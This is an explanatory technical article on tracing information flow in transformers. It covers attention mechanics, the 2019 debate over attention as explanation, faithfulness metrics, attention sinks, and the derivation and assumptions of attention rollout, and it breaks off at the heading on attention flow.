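# Attention rollout and intervention methods for tracing information flow in transformers

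## How tokens exchange information in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use a version of it. The network assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), revises these vectors layer by layer, and converts one or more of the final vectors into an output, such as a probability for each possible next token.

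Each layer contains an attention step, which passes information between tokens in proportion to a set of weights. People often inspect these weights to learn why a model produced an output, but the structure of the layer makes them an incomplete record of what the model used. Some methods, such as attention rollout, try to address this by combining the weights of all layers into one estimate. Intervention methods change something inside a running model and measure how the output changes. Both kinds of method aim to find which input tokens shaped the output and how their information reached it.

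### One token through one layer

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) uses the example input "the key to the cabinets". The task is to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. The verb should be singular to agree with "key", even though the nearer noun, "cabinets", is plural. If each word is one token and the model predicts from the last position, information about "key" has to move from position 2 to position 5.

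The vector $x_i^{l}$ at position $i$ after layer $l$ has $d$ entries. The starting vector $x_i^{0}$ is the embedding the model looks up for the token at that position. Most current models begin a layer by normalizing its input vector (rescaling it to a standard size) to get $\hat{x}_i$. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. A simpler version, RMSNorm, leaves out the subtraction.

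An attention head then multiplies $\hat{x}_i$ by three learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to produce a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Queries and keys determine how strongly one position draws on another, and values are the content it draws. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of each position $j$, divides by the square root of $d_h$ (the number of entries in a query), and puts the resulting scores through a softmax:

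$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

$a_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives token $j$. It lies between 0 and 1, and the weights a token gives in one head sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The head averages the value vectors with these weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, which restores it to $d$ entries. A layer has $H$ heads, each with its own matrices. The layer adds the outputs of all of them to the vector it started from, and a feed-forward network (FFN) then processes the sum. With superscripts for layer $l$ and head $h$, the whole update is

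$$z_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j} a_{ij}^{l,h}\, v_j^{l,h}\, W_O^{l,h}$$

$$x_i^{l} = z_i^{l} + \mathrm{FFN}^{l}\left(\mathrm{Norm}(z_i^{l})\right)$$

Here $z_i^{l}$ is the vector halfway through the layer. The feed-forward network multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix.

The terms $x_i^{l-1}$ and $z_i^{l}$ on the right-hand sides are the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Because of it, position 5 still carries information about "cabinets" after the layer, whatever the heads add. The attention weights don't include this connection, so a head may give position 5 a weight of 0.01 on itself even though most of that position's vector passes through unchanged.

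Older models, such as the one by Vaswani's team, normalize after each addition. The encoder layer described in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) does the same. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) report in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that modern models consistently normalize before each block. In the older arrangement, every layer rescales the residual path along with the block's output, which matters for any method that estimates how much each source contributed to a vector.

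### Attention as the only link between positions

The sum over $j$ is the only place in the update where one position's vector depends on another's. Normalization, the residual connection and the feed-forward network each work on a single position. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, turned this observation into a theorem and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics. They begin with one head and ask how its output at position $i$ responds to a small change $\delta$ in the normalized vector at an earlier position $j$. In the notation above, with $\bar{v}_i$ for the weighted average of the values, the response is

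$$a_{ij}\left[\delta W_V + \frac{q_i \cdot (\delta W_K)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,(v_j - \bar{v}_i)\right] W_O$$

The first term in the brackets is the change in the content at position $j$. The second comes from the change in its key, which shifts weight towards position $j$ or away from it. Both are multiplied by $a_{ij}$, so a head with zero weight on $j$ passes on nothing from that position. Xu and colleagues apply this argument layer by layer to show that if no chain of attention leads from one position to another, a small change at the first has no effect on the second.

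The theorem covers only small changes. A large change to a token can alter its key enough to increase its attention weight, and Xu and colleagues construct a head in which changing a token with a weight of about two billionths can still flip the output. The converse of the theorem is also false, because a head can put nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector $W_O$ maps to zero, so the token adds nothing to the head's output.

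Hybrid models are another exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary along the sequence. A token can erase earlier content from this summary without any later position attending to that token, and attention weights do not reflect the erasure.

### Encoders and decoders

In an encoder, every position attends to every other. BERT, the Google model used in much of the early work on attention, is an encoder. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind most current chatbots, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

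In an encoder, "key" and "cabinets" can each receive information from the other. In a decoder, the vector at "key" depends on just "the key", so only later positions can combine information from both nouns.

The mask also gives information from early tokens more paths to the last position. For information travelling to position 5 over two layers, information from position 1 can be at any of positions 1 to 5 after the first layer, while information from position 4 can be only at position 4 or 5. Abnar and Zuidema, who worked with encoders, warned that their measures would be biased towards the first tokens if applied to a decoder without correction. Separately, the first token in many decoders receives heavy attention while contributing little content, a phenomenon known as an attention sink.

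### Heads, and what averaging them discards

The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Qwen3-8B, an open model that several recent studies use, has 32 in each of its 36 layers, or 1,152 in all. Heads differ in which tokens they attend to. They also differ in how they transform the information from those tokens, because each head has its own value and output matrices.

A raw attention map is the table of weights $a_{ij}$ for one head, or the average of these tables over a layer's heads. Averaging preserves the total weight on each token but loses track of which head it came from. This matters because heads do not all transform values in the same way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares heads in one layer that have similar weights because they all attend to the previous token, and finds that they largely write to different subspaces, meaning different sets of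 directions in the vector.

In the extreme case, one head cancels another's contribution. In an example constructed by Xu and colleagues, head A puts 0.6 of its attention weight on one passage and 0.4 on another. Head C puts all its weight on the first passage and writes the exact negative of A's contribution from that passage. The average attention is 0.8 for the first passage and 0.2 for the second, yet only the second affects the output. The example doesn't show how often trained models come close to this, but it disproves any general rule that more average attention means more influence.

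### What a position holds in the upper layers

In the first layer, a head that attends to position 5 draws on the word "cabinets" and its place in the sentence. By the second layer, position 5 holds a blend of "cabinets" and whatever it drew from the other words, so a later head that attends to position 5 draws on that blend. This is usually called context mixing, a term from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*.

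*Some intuitions about transformers* (Arora, 2022) explains that head 4.11 in GPT-2 small moves information about each token to the next one. A head in layer 5 can then get information about a pair of words by attending to a single position. So a head that puts a large weight on position 5 may be retrieving information about word 4.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much BERT mixes information between tokens. They used gradients to compute how sensitive each vector in each layer was to each input token, then scaled each vector's results to sum to 1. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. Their inputs averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token under 2%. A position's own token usually remained the largest contributor, but in the last two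 layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

The same study found that a simple learned mapping could identify the original token from its final-layer vector 93% of the time when choosing among the tokens of the same input. A vector can therefore identify its token even when most of its content comes from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues concluded that attention maps show attention between vectors that mix information from many tokens, so it is unsafe to read them as attention between words.

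Token identity does not fade steadily in every newer model. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained similar probes on Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Token identity was easiest to recover in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle. It became somewhat easier to recover in later layers, then harder again near the output.

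The vector at one position can hold information about other tokens in the text. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Rep2Text*, trained a system to reconstruct 16-token Wikipedia passages from the vector at the last position alone, and it recovered roughly half the tokens. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a decoder two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position, so in principle that vector identifies the whole prompt. The proof counts any difference, however tiny, so it doesn't show which tokens the model relies on.

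In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much context a single position holds by trying to reconstruct the preceding text from it, using models of the OPT, Phi and Llama families. Punctuation and determiners such as "the" gave the best reconstructions, and nouns were among the worst. Attention to a comma may therefore retrieve the clause before it. Deleting punctuation from exam questions lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 43.0% to 41.9%, but this is weak evidence that the model used the context stored at the punctuation, because deletion also makes the text stranger.

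Experiments on name copying suggest that intermediate tokens, besides storing information, can affect where later positions attend, even when they carry none of the content. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts that mention a name and ask for it back. They blocked the other words of the prompt from attending to the name but let the answering position attend to it. The model then produced a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell", almost half the time. Yet the other words mostly did not store the name. In two of the five prompt templates, the block reduced the answering position's attention to the name in late layers, and restoring that attention repaired nearly all the failures.

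### Routes through the network

Since each layer adds to what it receives, information can take many routes from an input token to the output. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with a minimal network that has two layers, one attention head in each, and no feed-forward networks. With the attention weights held fixed, the output is a sum of four terms, one for each route: through the residual connection alone, through the first head only, through the second head only, and through both heads in turn.

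With $H$ heads and $L$ layers, the same count gives $(H+1)^L$ terms, because in every layer information either passes through one of the heads or stays on the residual path. For the dimensions of Qwen3-8B, that is about $5 \times 10^{54}$ terms, before counting the different token positions information can pass through along the way. Feed-forward networks prevent the output from being separated into these terms, because a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into one part per term.

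Most of these routes presumably carry almost no information. In Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues compared the direct route, in which the position producing the output attends straight to a given part of the prompt, with the full effect of removing that part. The direct route accounted for a median of 71% of the full effect, which leaves a substantial remainder for indirect routes. Even on the direct route, the vectors at the source may already contain information from other words.

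The evidence on where in the network the transfer happens is mixed. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed the contribution of attention to context from a chosen layer onwards in a GPT-style model. Predictions generally changed less when the suppression began at a later layer. They take this as a sign that attention gathers context first and the feed-forward networks then refine each position separately. However, starting later also affects fewer layers, so some reduction in the effect was to be expected. In the name-copying experiments on Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the layers that fetched the name were all in the second half of the network, with one important group close to the end.

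## Faithfulness, and how raw attention maps fare against it

An explanation of a model's output can convince people and still be wrong about how the model produced it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. A raw attention map that highlights "key" in "the key to the cabinets" is plausible to anyone who knows English grammar, but its plausibility is not evidence that the model used "key" to predict the verb.

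The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a plausible but wrong explanation of what the prediction was based on. Tests of how well people perform with an explanation can fail to detect such errors. In a thought experiment from the same paper, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlighted words had no special influence on the model.

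Agreement with human-marked evidence also measures only plausibility. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) note this about their own benchmark, *ERASER*, in which people marked the passages that support each answer. In image recognition, for example, a classifier may recognize a car partly from the road beneath it. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that comparing the explanation map with a box drawn around the car would penalize the map for correctly including the road.

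Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which the explanation fails. They propose asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

### Measuring faithfulness by removal

Most automatic tests of faithfulness remove part of the input and measure how the output changes. If an explanation is faithful, removing a token it ranks highly should change the output more than removing one it ranks low.

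The simplest measure is the blank-out score. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each token $j$ of an input $x$ in turn with a token that stands for an unknown word, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer $y$ fell:

$$b_j = p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x \text{ with token } j \text{ blanked out})$$

If blanking out "key" lowers the probability of a singular verb from 0.9 to 0.3, "key" scores 0.6. They compared these scores with attention weights using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The blank-out score measures the change in the correct answer's probability, so it is hard to interpret on inputs where the model gave a different answer. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) uses a variant that sets the token's embedding to zero. In ten models, this variant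 and gradients gave nearly the same average influence for each position.

A deletion curve removes inputs cumulatively, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and plots the model's probability for its original answer against the share of inputs removed. Petsiuk and colleagues, who worked with images, summarize the curve by the area under it. A small area means the probability fell quickly, which favors the explanation. As a rough guide, *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird. An earlier version of the test, in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), also removes regions in the reverse order and measures the gap between the two curves.

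For language models that write whole responses, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use the top-$k$ drop. It removes the $k$ highest-scoring parts of the context, often sentences, and measures the fall in the log-probability of the response $Y$ that the model originally gave:

$$\text{drop}_k = \log p(Y \mid \text{full context}) - \log p(Y \mid \text{context without the top } k \text{ parts})$$

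If the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the log-probability drops by about 2.3. Since $Y$ is the model's own response, the measure applies equally to right and wrong answers.

The top-$k$ drop tests only the head of the ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all of it, by checking whether the scores predict the effects of random removals. *TRAK* (2023) introduced it for methods that trace a model's behavior to its training examples. The experimenter removes many random sets of parts, records the probability of $Y$ each time, and adds up the scores of the parts that remain. With $S_1, \dots, S_m$ for the sets that remain, $s_i$ for the score of part $i$, and $\rho$ for Spearman's correlation,

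$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left(\left\{p(Y \mid S_1), \dots, p(Y \mid S_m)\right\},\ \left\{\sum_{i \in S_1} s_i, \dots, \sum_{i \in S_m} s_i\right\}\right)$$

Suppose sentences A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1. The predicted value is 5 if A and C remain, 4 if only A remains, and 3 if B and C remain. The LDS is 1 if the actual probabilities rank in the same order, regardless of their size. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) still lists the top-$k$ drop and the LDS as the existing measures for this task.

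All these measures have weaknesses. For example, removal can create odd inputs, and *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) raised a removal-based score for attention from 0.13 to 0.61 on one dataset without changing prediction accuracy.

### A token's total effect and its effect along one route

Blanking out "key" changes the vector at position 2 and may change every vector that draws on it. It also changes the queries and keys computed from these vectors, so later heads may attend to different tokens. The resulting change in the output is the token's total effect. To measure the token's effect along one route, a researcher changes only what passes along that route, such as what one head carries from position 2 to position 5, and holds the other routes fixed.

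An attention weight describes one step on one route. Because of context mixing, a map can be accurate about that step and still rank the input tokens wrongly. A token's large effects along two routes can also cancel, leaving a total effect near zero.

Ablation experiments differ in what they hold fixed. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes two ways to remove a head. Full ablation sets the head's output to zero and lets all later layers recompute their queries, keys and values. Pattern-preserving ablation records every attention weight in a normal run, then removes the head while keeping the recorded weights, so later heads combine altered content in the same proportions as before. The two methods gave similar results in that study, but they can differ because only full ablation includes the head's effect on later attention patterns.

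### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Three papers from 2019 tested attention weights in text models that predate today's language models. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running state. The most common kind in these studies, a bidirectional LSTM, reads in both directions and produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then computes the weighted average $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$, where $\alpha_t$ are the attention weights, and a classifier takes this average as input.

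Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of word importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on text classification, question answering and natural language inference. They measured a word's importance by removing it, which captures its total effect on the prediction, and by taking gradients with the attention weights held fixed, which leaves out any effect the word has by changing those weights.

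Agreement was weak in the recurrent models. Jain and Wallace measured it with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average values ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 for word removal and from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from the recurrent network, which mixed information between words before the attention layer averaged them.

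To test the second idea, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the attention weights, and the prediction often barely changed. Then, for each input, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction very little (by at most 0.01 for classification). In one negative film review, the original weights favored the word "waste", but the search found weights that favored "was" and gave the same prediction. Such alternatives were common, except in some cases where a few words settle the answer, as in hospital notes that show a patient has diabetes.

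The arithmetic makes such alternatives likely. With two classes, the weights affect the prediction only through one number, the weighted average of one score per word. The film reviews averaged 179 words. For a review of that length, fixing the weighted average and requiring the weights to sum to 1 still leaves 177 directions in which the weights can vary, as long as none becomes negative. So the search shows that many sets of weights would give the same prediction. It doesn't show that the original weights were uninvolved in the prediction, or that the trained network could have produced the alternatives. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the network might rarely or never generate them.

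Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding criterion. They asked whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of what those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and reran only the classifier. This isolates the effect of the attention layer from the effects of earlier layers.

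In Serrano and Smith's main recurrent models, removing the vector with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, but in 84% to 90% of the test documents neither removal changed the predicted class. They then removed vectors in order of attention weight until the prediction changed, and compared this with removing them in order of gradient. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

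Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations that Jain and Wallace had found. They objected to their search for alternative weights because it detached the weights from the network that computes them and treated each input separately. They also tested whether the models needed attention at all, and found that on two news datasets, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01. When equal weights work about as well as learned ones, shuffled weights should too, so those datasets cannot be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions.

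Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention. This succeeded on all four remaining datasets, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The alternative attention patterns were less extreme than those found input by input, but they came from working networks. They conceded that this should worry anyone who looks to attention for a single true explanation.

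They also found evidence that the original weights carry information. They gave these weights to a simple network that scores each word independently of its neighbors. For the diabetes notes, the network reached an F1 score of 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.404 with equal weights. Weights from the models trained to differ gave only 0.503, and on two sentiment datasets they did worse than equal weights. A second medical dataset was an exception. This test shows that the original weights pick out words that help predict the answer. It is weaker evidence that the original model relied on those words, since a different network made the predictions.

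Part of the disagreement is over whether two models that always give the same answers must reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg later made explicit. If they must, then different attention maps for the two models cannot both be faithful. But two networks can reach the same answers by different computations, so each map might be right about its own network. Finding an alternative model therefore shows that attention is not the only possible account of a prediction, but it doesn't show whether the map describes the model that produced it.

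Later work questioned how general the alternatives are. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argues that a model trained to copy another's predictions, mistakes included, tends to use similar patterns in the data, which limits how different its attention can be. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce attention different from the original model's on question answering and inference tasks.

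### Raw maps in transformers

None of the three 2019 papers tested a transformer. Jain and Wallace used models with one attention layer, as did Wiegreffe and Pinter. Some of Serrano and Smith's models had two, but they tested only the last. Their figures therefore don't apply directly to a network with many layers and heads, though the problem of mixed vectors also arises there.

Abnar and Zuidema's results fit this. They trained an encoder with six layers of eight heads on the singular-or-plural task, and it was right 96% of the time. They compared blank-out scores with the average attention from the special token that the model uses for classification. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly negative in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. Results varied greatly from sentence to sentence. In a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a compressed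 version of BERT, the correlation between raw attention and gradients was no higher than 0.12 in any layer they reported.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) report that attention identified the influential parts of the context accurately in some larger language models and very inaccurately in others. In one example, they asked Phi-3.5-mini for the length of a kicker's shortest field goal and looked at three heads. A plain average weights these heads equally, although one attended to the three distances in the text that the answer mentions and the other two attended mostly to unrelated words.

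Their method, AT2, instead learns a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ for each head $h$ in layer $l$. With $A_{lh}(i)$ for the total weight that the head gives to part $i$ of the context, averaged over the tokens of the response, the score is

$$s_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, A_{lh}(i)$$

AT2 learns the coefficients by fitting these scores to the measured effects of random removals on a set of training examples. It needs no further removals on new examples, yet it performed about as well as methods that run many removals for each one. Attention weights thus contain usable information about influence, but in this case learning which heads to trust required interventions.

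### Attention sinks

Much of the weight in a raw map can go to an attention sink, which in many decoders is the marker at the start of every text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to this marker. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and reported sinks at separator tokens in BERT and background patches in image models.

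A common explanation is that the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant to it. If the weight goes to a token with a small value vector, the head adds almost nothing, and the residual connection carries the existing vector forward nearly unchanged. Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head in Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the opening marker. In their example, the marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

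Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing between tokens. They derive an upper limit on how sensitive the final vector at position $i$ can be to the input at position $j$, treating attention weights as fixed:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_i^{L}}{\partial x_j^{0}} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } j \to i}\ \prod_{l=1}^{L} \bar{a}^{\,l}$$

Here $C$ is a constant, and $\bar{a}^{\,l}$ is the strength of the path's step in layer $l$. This strength combines the attention weights of all heads and, where the path stays at one position, a term for the residual connection. Attention weight on the sink is unavailable to other steps. If the sink takes 80% in each of two layers, the other tokens share the remaining 20%, so a path with two attention steps between those tokens can carry roughly 1/25 of what it otherwise might.

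When the researchers removed the opening marker from Gemma 7B's input, changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", altered the vectors of other tokens much more. This supports the argument, although removing the marker also gives the model a kind of input that was rare in its training. The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues found both.

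How a sink forms depends on the architecture. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the process in the smallest GPT-2. This model adds a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query in a head, so the attention score for position $j$ includes the term $b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$, which is the same whichever position is attending. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position 1 into a few very large entries, which line up with the query bias and give position 1 a high score from almost every position.

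The researchers tested this by changing one component at a time. Normally, tokens in the second half of a text attended to position 1 with an average weight of 0.563 in the layers studied. Removing the query bias reduced this to 0.251, and replacing the position vector with the one for position 2 reduced it to 0.017. Erasing the word at position 1 but keeping its position vector left the weight at 0.561, so the sink depends on the position and hardly on the word. Other models lack one or more of these components and still develop sinks, so sinks must be able to form in several ways. Su and colleagues report that gated attention, which can scale down a head's output directly, reduces sinks.

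To see how a sink affects a raw map, suppose a head has the following weights at the last position of "the key to the cabinets", and all other weights are zero. The length of a value vector here means its length after multiplication by the head's output matrix.

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker (sink) | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 10% |
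| "key" | 0.15 | 4.0 | 0.60 | 77% |
| "cabinets" | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 13% |

The map shows the attention sink as the main source, but most of the content comes from the token "key". Norm-based corrections replace the attention weight with the product of that weight and the norm of the value vector. This product ignores direction, so it can still mislead when contributions cancel.

A sink with little content can still have a large effect through the softmax. Setting its value vector to zero would remove only the 0.08 in the table. Blocking the head's attention to it would raise the weight on "key" to 0.75 and on "cabinets" to 0.25, making both contributions five times as large. Deleting the sink from a heat map and rescaling the remaining weights causes a similar distortion, making a nearly inactive head with 99% of its weight on the sink look as active as a head with 10% there.

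## Attention rollout and attention flow

A raw attention map covers one layer, but information about a word may need several steps to reach the output. In a blog post, Abnar (2020) gives an example from a small encoder that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. For "the key to the cabinets", CLS, the special token this network uses for classification, attends almost equally to every position in the last layer. But in layer 1 the missing verb's position attends mostly to "key", and in layer 3 CLS attends mostly to the verb's position. Information about "key" could have reached CLS through those two steps, neither of which appears in the last layer's map.

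Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to combine the attention maps of all layers into one score per input token. Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link and multiplies these proportions across layers. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a link and computes the maximum flow from an input token to the output. Both methods use only the attention weights from a single run of the model.

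### Deriving rollout

Rollout is exact for a simplified transformer. Suppose that each head copies vectors unchanged instead of transforming them with $W_V$ and $W_O$, that a layer averages its heads instead of adding them, and that there is no normalization or feed-forward network. Let $\bar{A}^l$ be the average of the attention matrices in layer $l$, with receiving tokens as rows. The update for all positions is then

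$$X^{l} = X^{l-1} + \bar{A}^{l} X^{l-1} = (I + \bar{A}^{l})\,X^{l-1}$$

Here $X^l$ holds one token vector per row. The identity matrix $I$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it represents the residual connection. Each row of $I + \bar{A}^l$ sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix to make the rows sum to 1 again:

$$\hat{A}^{l} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{l} + 0.5\,I$$

This sets the mixing weight λ to one half, crediting attention and the residual path equally. Rollout is the product of these matrices, with the top layer on the left:

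$$R = \hat{A}^{L}\,\hat{A}^{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}^{1}$$

In the simplified network, $X^L = 2^L R X^0$. Row $i$ of $R$ therefore gives the exact share of each input token in the final vector at position $i$, and the shares sum to 1. For a classifier, the relevant row is usually the CLS row.

Abnar and Zuidema also describe a version for a single head, which multiplies that head's attention map by the rollout of the layers below. They still average the heads in those lower layers because all of those heads have already changed the vectors that the single head takes as input.

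### Rollout as a sum over paths

Writing out the matrix product shows what each entry of $R$ contains:

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \hat{A}^{L}_{i\,k_{L-1}} \cdots \hat{A}^{2}_{k_2 k_1}\, \hat{A}^{1}_{k_1 j}$$

Each term corresponds to one path down the network, from position $i$ at the top, through one position $k_l$ after each intermediate layer $l$, to input token $j$. The term is the product of the weights along that path, and $R_{ij}$ is the sum over all paths. A ten-token sentence in a six-layer network has 100,000 paths between each output position and each input token, but the matrix product computes the sum without listing them.

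A small example has three tokens in the order "key", "cabinets", CLS, and two layers. In layer 1, "key" attends only to itself, "cabinets" attends mostly to "key", and CLS attends mostly to itself:

$$\bar{A}^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{A}^{1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, the CLS row is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so the raw map gives "cabinets" eight times as much weight as "key". Mixing in the identity matrix turns this row into (0.05, 0.4, 0.55). The table shows how much of each word reaches CLS through each intermediate position.

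| Position after layer 1 | Weight from CLS in layer 2 | Path to "key" | Path to "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "key" | 0.05 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 0 = 0 |
| "cabinets" | 0.40 | 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| CLS | 0.55 | 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 | 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 |
| Total | | 0.265 | 0.295 |

The remaining 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 comes from CLS itself, so the rollout for CLS is (0.265, 0.295, 0.44). "Cabinets" still scores slightly higher than "key". Most of the score for "key" comes through the position of "cabinets", which already contained information about "key" after layer 1.

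Accounting for the residual connection changes the result substantially here. Multiplying the raw maps alone gives (0.76, 0.18, 0.06), where the weight on "key" is about four times the next largest.

### What rollout assumes

Each simplification in the derivation is an assumption about the real network:

- Heads copy vectors unchanged. A real head's value and output matrices can shrink a vector almost to nothing, as happens at an attention sink, but rollout still credits the sink with its full weight.
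- A head takes everything at a position in proportion. If the vector at "cabinets" is 40% "key", rollout assumes that 40% of whatever a later head takes from it is also "key". A real head can pick out the directions that hold information about one word and ignore the rest.
- All heads matter equally. Multiplying averaged maps gives the same result as averaging over every combination of heads, one from each layer. In a trained model, one head may depend on the output of a particular lower head and ignore the others.
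- Contributions never cancel. Attention weights can't be negative, so if two heads write opposite vectors from the same token, both raise its score.
- The residual path carries half of the result at every position in every layer. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, call this equal split a drawback of the method.
- Normalization and feed-forward networks preserve each token's share. In fact a feed-forward network can amplify what came from one word and suppress what came from another.
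- Attention weights are fixed. Rollout gives a token no credit for changing where other tokens attend.
- Everything in the final vector matters to the output, whatever the output is. An image classifier might give some probability to both "cat" and "dog", but rollout produces the same map for either answer.

In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) raised several of these points and observed that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens. They kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the plain attention weights with class-specific scores that use gradients.

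More recent users of rollout make narrower claims for it. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) applied it to transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, with one token per variable. Rollout's ranking of the variables correlated only weakly with the ranking from a gradient-based estimate of each variable's contribution to the prediction, though the two agreed on some of the top variables. They treat rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not as a causal explanation of the prediction.

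### Attention flow

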